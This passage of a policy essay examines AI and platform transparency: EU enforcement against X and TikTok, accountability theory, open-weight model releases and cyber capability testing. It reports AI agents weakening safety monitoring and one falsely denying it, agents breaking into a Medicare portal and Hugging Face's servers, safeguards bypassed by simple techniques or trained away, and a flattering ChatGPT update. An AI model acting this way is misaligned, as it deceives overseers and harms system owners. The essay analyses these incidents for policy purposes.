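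Platforms object that internal data contains trade secrets. Under the regulation, commercial considerations are a reason to change how researchers get access, but not automatic grounds for refusing it. For example, researchers may have to work in a secure computing environment from which they can't copy the data. Casper and colleagues proposed a similar arrangement for auditing AI models. Researchers must also declare that they have no commercial interest in the project and promise to publish their results free of charge.

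The procedure can take nearly eight months, or longer if the regulator extends its deadline for a decision. The regulator has 80 working days to decide on an application. If it approves, the company has 15 calendar days to ask for changes and the regulator another 15 to respond. The company can then ask for mediation, which may add 5 working days for the request, 20 to appoint a mediator and 40 for the mediation itself. A researcher studying the feed's history could accept this delay, but X changes its action weights every few weeks, so someone studying the current feed might receive data about an old version.

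### The fine on X

On December 5, 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Digital Services Act. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) lists three grounds. X sold blue check marks that misled users about who was behind an account, which made scams easier. Its public archive of advertisements was unreliable and left out too much. X also obstructed researchers' access to public data, in breach of Article 40(12).

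None of these grounds concerned how X ranks posts. They were easier to prove because an investigator can search an advertising archive or apply for data and record what happens. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* explains that researchers could no longer get the data independently and that X's application process was full of obstacles.

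In response to the decision, X committed to a plan to improve the archive, process researchers' applications faster, give them the data free of charge and stop forbidding eligible researchers to collect public data automatically. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), the board of national regulators called the plan as a whole insufficient, mainly because of the measures for auditing it, but the Commission accepted it with clarifications in July 2026. X has until January 2027 to carry it out and must then submit an outside audit.

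X is also trying to get the decision annulled. heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations* lists three cases filed on February 16, 2026, by X's companies, by X.AI Holdings and by Musk. The summary of X.AI's case in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026) contains eight arguments. Several concern whether X.AI can be liable for X at all. In the seventh, which matters most for researchers, X.AI argues that the Commission read duties into Article 40(12) that aren't there. If the court agrees, other platforms could also give researchers less access to data.

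In September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X in court. A Commission spokesman replied that the EU has a "sovereign right" to make laws that protect its citizens (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

### Investigations of the feeds themselves

The Commission can demand information that platforms do not publish. Article 40 lets it demand data and have a company explain how its recommender system works and how the company tested it. Article 69 lets it inspect a company's premises, and Article 72 lets it order access to databases and algorithms. In January 2025 the Commission told X to hand over internal documents about its recommender system and recent changes to it, and to preserve documents about future changes.

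In 2026 the European Commission extended the case on X that it had opened in December 2023. The Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced the extension together with a separate investigation into Grok. According to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*, the older case now covers X's switch to a ranking system based on Grok.

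| Platform | Subject | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| X | Whether X assessed and reduced the risks of its recommender system | Investigation extended in January 2026 |
| X | Whether X assessed and reduced the risks of Grok | Investigation opened in January 2026 |
| TikTok | Addictive design, including the recommender system | Preliminary findings in February 2026 |
| TikTok | Protection of minors' accounts, including recommendation of their videos to strangers | Preliminary findings in July 2026 |
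| TikTok | "Rabbit holes" of similar videos | Preliminary findings in November 2026 |
| Facebook and Instagram | Addictive design, including recommendation algorithms | Findings announced in July 2026 |

In February the European Commission said TikTok should adapt its recommender system, introduce effective breaks and disable endless scrolling after a while. TikTok called the Commission's findings "categorically false", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. In July the Commission said TikTok should also stop recommending minors' videos to other users in the For You feed. The same month it criticised Facebook and Instagram for endless scrolling, automatic playback, notifications and personalised recommendations, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026).

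The November findings give the most detail on how a feed works. The Commission argues that when a user watches videos about sadness, isolation or body image, TikTok shows more and more of them. The investigators chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, because the harm that concerned them comes from repetition.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that 5 per cent of the videos in a feed are sad, and that a user watches each of those for 30 seconds but other videos for only 10. If the software gives each type of video the same share of the next batch as it had of the user's watching time, the share of sad videos in the second batch is

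(0.05 × 30) / (0.05 × 30 + 0.95 × 10) ≈ 0.14, or 14 per cent.

In the next three batches the share rises to 32, 59 and 81 per cent. Nothing in the software refers to sadness, so a person reading the code would have to know how this user behaves to predict the result. If the user refreshes the feed and the share falls back to 5 per cent, it returns to 81 per cent after four more batches. TikTok's real system is much more complicated, but the Commission likewise found that refreshing helps only briefly.

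It also found that TikTok's methods for adding variety were ineffective and that tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while. It calls for TikTok to base recommendations on what users say they want instead of on signals such as watch time. In the example, the share of sad videos would then stay at 5 per cent unless the user asked for more.

Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, describes how the Commission reached these findings. Its staff spent two and a half years building tools for such investigations, obtained internal documents and data, and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. One official said the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". In AI auditing terms, the Commission combined black-box tests with outside-the-box access to documents. This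 supports the argument in *Regulating high-reach AI* (2024) that the disclosures platforms must make to their overseers matter most for understanding the combined risks of recommender systems.

Internal records can also contain the results of experiments that outsiders can't run. Martin cites a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review. The company reportedly kept about 10 per cent of its users as a control group, who did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. A comparison that large could measure the effect of the changes quite precisely. The public learned of the test from journalists, but researchers can now request results of this kind under Article 40.

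The Commission keeps its test methods secret so that platforms can't prepare for them. TikTok may examine the evidence and reply, but other people cannot repeat the tests, so they have to take more on trust than they do with CAISI's tests of open-weight models.

The proposed KIDS Act, which the Commission introduced in September 2026, would forbid platforms from relying only on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Officials said the TikTok investigation directly inspired this rule.

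### China and the United States

Since March 2022, China has required companies to register recommendation algorithms used in services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Within ten working days of launching such a service, a company must tell the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, what type of algorithm it uses and where, and submit an assessment of its own system and a text for publication. The public gets little more than a name and a short description of what the algorithm does. The first public list, in August 2022, had 30 entries, from companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Providers of generative AI services have also had to file since 2023.

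Chinese users also have a right to switch off personalised recommendations, which resembles Article 38. But the same rules require companies to promote "mainstream" values, and outsiders can't see whether the regulator uses the filings to protect users or to control what they read. Companies have to answer to the regulator, but the public can't judge how well this works.

In the United States, the constitutional protection of free speech limits what governments can make companies disclose. A 2022 California law required large social media companies to report to the state twice a year on how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference. X sued, and in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) a federal appeals court ruled that the reporting requirement was probably unconstitutional. States can usually require a business to disclose plain facts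 about its products, but the court thought these reports went further because a company would have to take a position on what counts as hate speech or disinformation.

The court therefore applied the strictest test, which requires the state to have a compelling reason and use the narrowest means. The judges suggested that California could, for example, have made companies disclose whether they moderated certain categories of content without requiring them to define those categories publicly. In a February 2025 settlement, the state agreed not to enforce the disputed rules.

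The case was about moderation, so it doesn't settle whether a state could make X publish its action weights. Such a rule might have a better chance in court, since how much more a reply counts than a like, such as ten times as much, is a fact about a product. The European risk assessments look more vulnerable because they require a company to judge how its feed affects elections or public debate. That judgment is an opinion on a political question, similar to what California wanted companies to provide.

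### Feeds, chatbots and downloadable models

A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers, like one that runs a feed, can change the service overnight and has most of the records of how people use it. The TikTok case suggests that regulators should ask for those records and for the company's own experiments, as well as test the service from outside.

An OpenAI update from April 2025 shows why such experiments need careful reading. It made ChatGPT flatter its users so much that the company withdrew it within days. Before the release, A/B tests had suggested that users liked the new version, but some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off. A regulator who saw only the A/B results might have approved the update too. The testers' comments would have given the regulator a reason to look further.

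Outsiders can study a downloadable model without applying for access. Its weights don't change as people use it, so a test result will still hold for that file next year, whereas an audit of a feed may be out of date within weeks. But they would learn very little about how people use the model. TikTok can count how many users see a long run of sad videos, but the developer of a downloadable model may not know which companies are running it, and a person who runs it at home doesn't have to keep records.

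## Does disclosure make anyone answer for an AI system?

The EU's Digital Services Act backs its disclosure rules with a regulator that can question and fine platforms. When a developer publishes a model's weights, no one is assigned to examine them, and the developer does not have to reply to anyone who does.

### What accountability requires

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), a paper on whether EU institutions answer to anyone, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a "forum", such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

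The consequences can be informal, such as a ruined reputation. The forum doesn't have to impose them itself, so an ombudsman who can't punish anyone can still be effective by reporting to a parliament that can. But some consequence must be possible, or the actor is only supplying information.

| What accountability requires | What publishing a model's weights supplies |
|---|---|
| An obligation to explain | None, if the developer chose to publish and can keep the next model secret |
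| An account of conduct | Very little. Weights determine how the model responds, but do not record who approved it or which faults the developer knew about |
| A forum that can ask questions | Anyone can test the model, but nobody gains a right to an answer from the developer |
| A judgement | Researchers, customers and journalists can form one |
| Possible consequences | Bad publicity and lost customers. Fines and damages depend on the law |

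Bovens calls openness a very important prerequisite for accountability, because forums need information, but not a form of accountability in itself. A forum can also get information that has not been published. For example, under Kroll and colleagues' scheme, a court can order an operator to reveal a secret rule. The European Commission's fine on X had all the elements in the table.

Publication could still make developers more careful before release. Bovens notes that those who expect to be judged badly often change their plans to avoid it. A developer who knows that thousands of strangers will test a model has a reason to test it first.

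### The limits of looking inside

Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, argued that people too easily equate seeing inside a system with being able to govern it. Several of the ten limits of transparency they list concern the people who are supposed to use the information, who are left to find it, interpret it and act on it. Disclosure has little effect on companies that can withstand public criticism, such as data brokers. A company can also hide an important fact by releasing too much information, for example by answering a request for records with hundreds of reams of paper.

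Disclosure is also limited because even a system's makers may not understand it. When Google's photo software labelled Black people as gorillas, its engineers could not say precisely where the fault lay, even though they had complete access.

Ananny and Crawford conclude that people should look "across" a system, at the institutions and people around the code as well as the code itself. Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 support this conclusion. If xAI's account is right, the posts came from an interaction between outdated code, standing instructions and other users' posts, and nobody could have found that interaction in the weights.

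The best reply is that most of these limits are reasons to find better readers rather than to publish less. *Transparent to whom* makes the related argument that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience. A borrower who can't interpret the lender's three weights could go to a consumer group that employs someone who can, and one such reader is enough for all the lender's customers. Similarly, a few careful readers of X's code checked an executive's claim for everybody else. Ananny and Crawford themselves accept that access to code may be necessary, though not sufficient. Their alternative is mainly a set of questions to ask about a system, and a regulator couldn't work out from them what to demand from a company.

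However, the reply doesn't answer their point about power. A consumer group that finds the −3 still needs a way to make the lender remove it.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

The best-known test of whether disclosure changes conduct comes from restaurants. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station aired hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens. From January 1998 the county issued a standard card with a hygiene grade after each inspection, and most of its cities soon required restaurants to display it in the window. Inspectors had been inspecting restaurants for years, so the main change was that customers could see the result.

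*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5 per cent. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score. Afterwards, restaurants with an A earned about 5 per cent more than those with a B. Inspectors might have become more generous, so Jin and Leslie also looked at hospital admissions for food-borne illness, and found that the cards had reduced them by 20 per cent.

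The result became a standard argument for disclosure, and nearly 30 places around the world introduced restaurant grades after it appeared. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) set out to build on it in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, but ended up disputing it. They collected 26 years of hospital data, compared with five in the original study, and found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California before the grade cards were introduced, and that admissions were already falling as it subsided. When they applied the original method to neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading, they found the same "effect".

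The calculation compares the change in Los Angeles with the change nearby, and then subtracts the same comparison for digestive illnesses that don't come from food. These are the changes in the logarithm of admissions after January 1998, in the original five years of data:

| Type of illness | Los Angeles | Rest of Southern California | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food-borne | −0.19 | −0.19 | 0.00 |
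| Other digestive | +0.08 | +0.09 | −0.01 |

A change of −0.19 is a fall of about 17 per cent, and it happened in both places. Subtracting the second difference from the first leaves about 0.01 (0.02 before rounding), so the cards had no visible effect. Jin and Leslie's model gives −0.28 for the same comparison because it uses a single trend outside Los Angeles for both types of illness. That trend, −0.05, is the average of two changes in opposite directions.

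Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion in a reply to *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. Admissions did fall markedly compared with central and Northern California. Jin and Leslie acknowledged that the fall was not significant compared with the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have improved hygiene there too. But Ho and colleagues tested for such spillovers and found no significant sign of them, and the outbreak explains why admissions started falling years before the cards. Ho and colleagues have the better account, though food-borne admissions are rare enough that both studies could have missed a modest benefit.

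Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue. The revenue finding does not depend on the fall in illness, but the higher scores are now harder to interpret, because that fall was the main evidence that kitchens had become cleaner and inspectors had not just become more lenient. In *Fudging the Nudge*, Ho (2012) had already studied more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions and found that New York's inspectors differed so much that its grades were unreliable.

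A later experiment in San Francisco put hygiene scores on the review site Yelp. According to *Digitizing Disclosure*, the scores reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12 per cent, compared with higher-scoring ones. A prominent alert on the worst restaurants reduced intentions to buy by a further 9 per cent and made those restaurants less likely to receive a second alert.

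Disclosure can affect a business's income when customers see a simple message as they choose and can easily go elsewhere. The business then has a reason to improve, or at least to get a better score. Loan applicants are in a weaker position than diners because they rarely know which model a bank uses and can't pick another. A company buying access to a model can switch suppliers, so a clear grade for something like resistance to malicious instructions might affect sales.

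Such a grade would also give developers a reason to train their systems for the test. Ho and colleagues cite a study in which report cards on heart surgery made patients worse off overall, because hospitals became choosier about whom they treated.

### Do developers of open models disclose the rest?

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured what the makers of large general-purpose models tell the public. It used 100 indicators: 34 about the resources that went into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 about the model and its release, and 36 about its use and effects. The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13, each on one leading model. Seven companies wrote their own reports. For the other six, the researchers gathered public information with help from an AI agent and checked what it found.

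The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The average fell partly because the researchers changed the index's indicators and made several harder to satisfy. Better evidence of growing secrecy is that only 30 per cent of the companies they contacted agreed to write a report, down from 74 per cent the year before. Developers that disclose voluntarily can also stop doing so. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

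Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the five developers with open-weight models outscored the eight with closed ones in every broad area. But among the five, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, whereas DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30, below the average for all 13 companies.

From the published figures, the open group averages about 50 and the closed group about 35. Without IBM, the open group's average drops to about 39, so one unusually forthcoming company accounts for most of the lead. Some of the remaining lead comes almost automatically from releasing weights. The release itself earns one point, and anyone who downloads a model can see its size and architecture, which six of the closed developers did not disclose.

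The groups also depend on which model the researchers chose to score. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) counts Mistral as closed because it scored the company on Mistral Medium 3, although Mistral has released the weights of other models.

A company's transparency score seems to depend more on its type of business than on whether it releases weights. The three highest scorers (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to businesses, and Writer's model was closed. Business customers may demand documents that consumers don't, though Wan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

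Only about ten of the 100 indicators concern ways to get an answer from a developer, such as a process for reporting flaws, a policy on legal action against well-meaning testers, or protection for whistleblowers. Even these mostly measure whether the developer has disclosed a policy, not whether it acts on the reports it receives.

### Who answers after an open release?

Forums often face what Bovens calls "the problem of many hands", in which so many people contributed to a decision that outsiders can't tell whom to blame. Within one organisation, a forum can hold responsible the organisation itself, its head, any member, or each person according to their contribution, which Bovens considers the fairest option. After an open release, however, the contributors may belong to separate organisations that have never had any contact.

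Suppose a developer releases a model that refuses to write threats. Someone else trains the refusals away and publishes the altered version, a hosting company offers it online, and a customer uses it to threaten a former partner.

| Party | What it controlled | What it could have to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The original training, the tests and the decision to release | Whether it tested how easily people could remove the refusals |
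| Modifier | The later training | Why it removed them, and whether it warned anyone |
| Host | The choice of model, the filters and the records | Why it offered this version, and what it did about complaints |
| User | The request and the use of the answer | The threats |

The user is responsible for the threats, but the victim may not be able to identify the user without the host's records. If the user ran the model at home, there may be no such records. Blaming the developer for everything would punish a careful developer as much as a careless one, but exempting the developer completely would remove its reason to test whether the model's refusals are easy to train away.

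Openness can help divide responsibility. If the original and altered weights are both public, an investigator can run the same requests through each and show that the refusals disappeared during the later training. If the altered weights are private, the host's claim may be the only evidence of which model it ran. The service on OpenRouter that advertised Llama 4 Maverick apparently returned answers from Google's Gemma 4, so someone harmed by those answers might have blamed Meta.

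Stable Diffusion is an example of the problem of many hands. LAION could answer for the links to abuse images in its dataset, but other organisations chose to train a model on that dataset and distribute the model.

### Europe's exemptions for open models

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act exempts developers of open general-purpose models from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, modify and redistribute the model freely. The Act's preamble excludes models that the developer charges for or otherwise monetises from this exemption.

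The Act does not require developers to release their training data or explain how to recreate it, so a model can be exempt without meeting the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI. Developers of exempt models must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content.

The exemption makes sense for information that people can get from the weights, such as a model's size, but less sense for the developer's tests and data, which the weights don't reveal. The scores of DeepSeek and Alibaba (32 and 26) are a reason to doubt that developers who publish weights will volunteer their tests and data.

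The most powerful models are not exempt from these documentation duties. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to pose a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

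A separate exemption covers complete AI systems released under open-source licences, but it does not apply to high-risk uses. Assessing people's creditworthiness is a high-risk use, so the lender could not avoid the rules by publishing its program.

The rules leave a gap for companies that modify models. Under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, such a company generally takes on a model developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 6 × 10²⁴ operations, the threshold would be 2 × 10²⁴. Training away a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so the modifier in the example would probably have no duties as a model developer, though other laws might still apply.

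### What California makes developers publish

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has no exemption for open models. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators. They may leave out trade secrets and details that would endanger security.

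This meets more of Bovens's requirements than releasing weights does. The company must explain its conduct, it can't lawfully ignore its own published framework, and the state's attorney general can sue. But the company writes the framework itself, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Under the AI Act, the maximum fine for a company with $20 billion in revenue would be $600 million.

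Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reports are confidential. The definition of an incident is narrow. It covers, for example, death or injury caused by a loss of control over a model, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

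### OpenAI's incident reports

OpenAI keeps the weights of its leading models secret, but it has published unusually frank accounts of their failures. By October 16, 2026, it had described 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, Fortune reported that month. These accounts describe what the agents did in particular situations. A researcher with a copy of the weights could have tested what an agent might do, but could not have learned from the weights that one had broken into a particular website.

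One of the agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June. The government did not learn of the breach until September, according to a November report by Information Age, an Australian technology publication. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The government had the best claim to an explanation, but for about three months it could not ask for one because OpenAI controlled when it found out.

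SB 53 would probably not have helped, because a break-in that injured nobody is unlikely to meet its definition of a critical safety incident, and any report would have gone to California, not Australia. Two cases that OpenAI described on October 20 come closer to the definition. Its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied it. The law covers these cases only if they materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI is in the best position to judge that, but it has an interest in denying it.

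OpenAI's board is another possible forum. Under an October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, a non-profit foundation controls the company. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website openly hostile to the arrangement, only two of the foundation's 11 directors do not also sit on the company's board. The other nine would be judging decisions they had helped to make. The second independent director joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the agreement's deadline. The attorney general had at least obtained that change by making it a condition, which publication alone could not have done.

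A duty to notify victims would deal with the Medicare case more directly. Data breach laws usually put this duty on the organisation that holds the data, which works badly when that organisation hasn't noticed the intruder. The law could instead require a company whose agent breaks into someone else's system to tell the owner within, say, 72 hours of discovering the break-in, and to publish an account later. The owner could then secure the system and ask questions while the records were still recent.

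## What does publishing weights cost in safety, and can auditors do without it?

When one of OpenAI's agents misbehaves, OpenAI can switch it off, because the model runs on the company's servers. A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses this option. It cannot recall the copies, see what people do with them or block a user planning a crime. If it finds a dangerous fault, the corrected version reaches only people who choose to install it. Anyone with the weights can also train away the model's refusals, often easily.

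People sometimes bypass the refusals of closed models too, but the developers have further defences outside the weights, such as filters and staff who watch for suspicious accounts. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute, developers cannot apply such defences to every copy once the weights are public.

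This matters little for a model that can't do anything dangerous. The current dispute is mostly about hacking, where open models have improved quickly and testers have measured their abilities in some detail.

### How far behind are open models?

AISI tested the leading open models on 70 short tasks in skills such as finding and exploiting software flaws. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model that was five months older. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier.

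AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months, down from a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations and can't tell whether a model that got stuck lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. The open models were also cheaper to run. One long attempt on a network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

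The gap gives defenders time to prepare if they can use the best closed models before attackers have something similar. But a few months is not long, given how slowly open-source projects have been fixing the flaws Anthropic reports to them.

AISI warned that its July figures did not show whether open models would soon match the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview had made in April. In the Anthropic report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) argue that open models have now matched it. They found that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, can also build complete attacks by itself. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts, depending on the test, but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on.

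Those percentages matter most when people use GLM-5.3 through somebody else's service. Even a rate of zero would have given little protection against someone who runs the model at home and can remove its refusals. The risk then depends on the model's ability. In tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm has recorded for an open model (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)). It still trailed the leading models.

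Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it gains if customers think open models are dangerous. OpenAI has the same commercial interest, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also responded to GLM-5.3 by publicly warning about open models with such skills.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the missing data

A developer can also try to keep a model from learning a dangerous skill. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with the material solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, while the released version solved 81 per cent. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 per cent.

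This kind of safeguard should be harder to undo than a refusal, because an attacker has to teach the model what it never learned. But the effect was small. The cut took away

(90.5 − 81) / (90.5 − 33.3) ≈ 0.17,

or about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Hacking probably draws on many of the same skills as ordinary programming, which Moonshot was trying to improve.

Moonshot can reply that the release made little difference to attackers, because DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash already scored 85.7 per cent by Moonshot's own measurements. This is a fair point about a single release, but if every developer compares its model only with the best one already available, models can keep getting more dangerous. The measurements also come from a company with a commercial reason to present its model as both powerful and responsibly made.

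The rise from 33.3 per cent is a problem for testing open models before release. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more training. K3's weights were already public, so another organisation with enough computing power could have tried the same thing. A tester who measured K3 only as Moonshot released it would have badly underestimated what it could do after further training.

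### The case for giving defenders the weights

The signatories of the July open letter expect a broad community to build better protections if it has the weights. There is something to this, since AISI itself uses open weights for some of its safety research. Public weights also remove a single point of failure. A hospital or bank that runs its own copy can keep working if the developer goes bankrupt, changes the model or stops offering it. (Thousands of organisations running the same open model may still share the same fault.)

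The best example for this argument is an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts open models for download. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an autonomous AI agent used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's servers in July. The agent collected passwords and other credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend.

Hugging Face then had a log of more than 17,000 events and wanted to use AI to work out what the intruder had done. Its staff first tried commercially hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The log was full of real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to running GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days. None of the attacker's data or the credentials in the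 log had to leave the company's systems.

Hugging Face did not yet know who was behind the attack. Fortune (2026) later reported that the intruder had been running on OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and that Anthropic's Opus and Fable had refused many of Hugging Face's requests. So keeping weights secret had not prevented the attack, and the safeguards on closed models had slowed Hugging Face down.

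The incident is a strong argument for defenders to have a capable model under their own control, but it doesn't show that publishing weights helps defenders more than attackers. GLM-5.2 was useful because it would handle attack code, and CAISI had recorded the same behavior as a weakness a week earlier. Providers of closed models could also approve security teams in advance so that safeguards don't block an investigation, but the teams would still have to send sensitive data to another company.

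Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It deserves credit for that restraint, since it signed the open letter and its business depends on open models.

Restricting dangerous models can be useful even if every criminal will eventually have one, because a six-month delay gives companies time to fix their software. An article in Lawfare nevertheless calls keeping such models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and recommends that governments concentrate on securing computer systems.

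Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, accepts that developers can't recall open models and that users can often remove the safeguards. But he opposes a ban, because Chinese models would then spread with no American alternative. He proposes that the US government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet standards of performance and safety. The plan depends on finding safeguards that users can't easily remove. AISI thinks several methods could reduce the risk, especially in combination, but it thinks none guarantees safety.

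### Anthropic's reply to the open letter

Dario Amodei answered the letter within days. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous abilities "a public good". He also argued that banning American companies from using Chinese models would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

He disagreed with the letter on two points, doubting that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that giving everyone access to an ability necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example was biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials, but producing and distributing a vaccine takes years. In Swire's model of secrecy and disclosure, this is a case where the defender can't change the defence before the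 next attempt.

Amodei said it seemed at least as likely that attackers gain more, but he did not claim to have shown this. He wants governments to settle the question by requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Weaker models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. He also wants stricter controls on selling chips to China and action against companies that train models on a rival's outputs on an industrial scale.

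People had accused Anthropic of trying to protect its business, and Amodei replied that shielding American AI companies from competition "has never been my goal". His opposition to a ban supports that claim, since a ban would have removed some of Anthropic's competitors from the American market. But his other two proposals would also hold back Chinese rivals, and a large company can afford mandatory tests more easily than a small one.

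Testing open and closed models alike is a reasonable rule, but a test is worth more before an open release. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous ability that would cause $100 million of harm, and that a test would detect it 60 per cent of the time. Testing before an open release then prevents an average of

0.05 × 0.6 × $100 million = $3 million

of harm. If the same model is closed and its developer can shut it down after a tenth of the harm has occurred, the test prevents only $300,000. The testers also need to examine different things. For a closed model, they can include the filters that will protect it in use. For an open one, they should assume that users will remove the refusals and train the model further.

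### Access before release, or instead of it

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) argues that some future models would be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. It suggests other ways to get the benefits of openness, including releasing a model in stages and giving selected researchers and auditors more access than the public has.

In a staged release, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August but held back the weights for about two weeks while selected security partners worked with the model in controlled environments (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). The company also said it would offer the most sensitive functions only to verified users. An AI governance researcher told the reporters Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying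 an open release.

Fixing one serious flaw in an open-source project takes about two weeks, so the partners had time for one round of repairs at best. They could not do much about the model's safeguards either, judging by the tests in September. Anthropic has kept Mythos Preview restricted for longer, but its partners use the model to inspect their own software, not to audit the model.

Government testers are better placed to do that. AISI has tested leading models since 2023, but it doesn't publish everything it learns. Its first trends report drew on tests of more than 30 models but presented aggregated results, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). A customer could learn from it that safeguards were improving in general, but not which product to avoid. The July 2026 comparison was more useful to customers because AISI named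 closed models as well as open ones.

Governments may also test a model too late. In July AISI said it would test Kimi K3 once Moonshot had published the weights. It later did so with CAISI, and they found that K3's safeguards did not block the development or use of attacks (The Decoder). If K3 had been a closed model, Moonshot could still have strengthened the safeguards for everyone.

Developers can also invite private evaluators. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three security incidents, which it had found by searching about 141,000 records of tests in which Claude might have had access to the internet. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, it noticed a set that its search had missed. That set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records.

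Anthropic found this incident itself, but only because an outsider was about to look. The arrangement's weakness is that the developer chooses the evaluator and agrees what it will see. Platforms' auditors under the EU's Digital Services Act depend on the companies they examine in a similar way, but researchers vetted by national regulators do not.

### Source code behind closed doors

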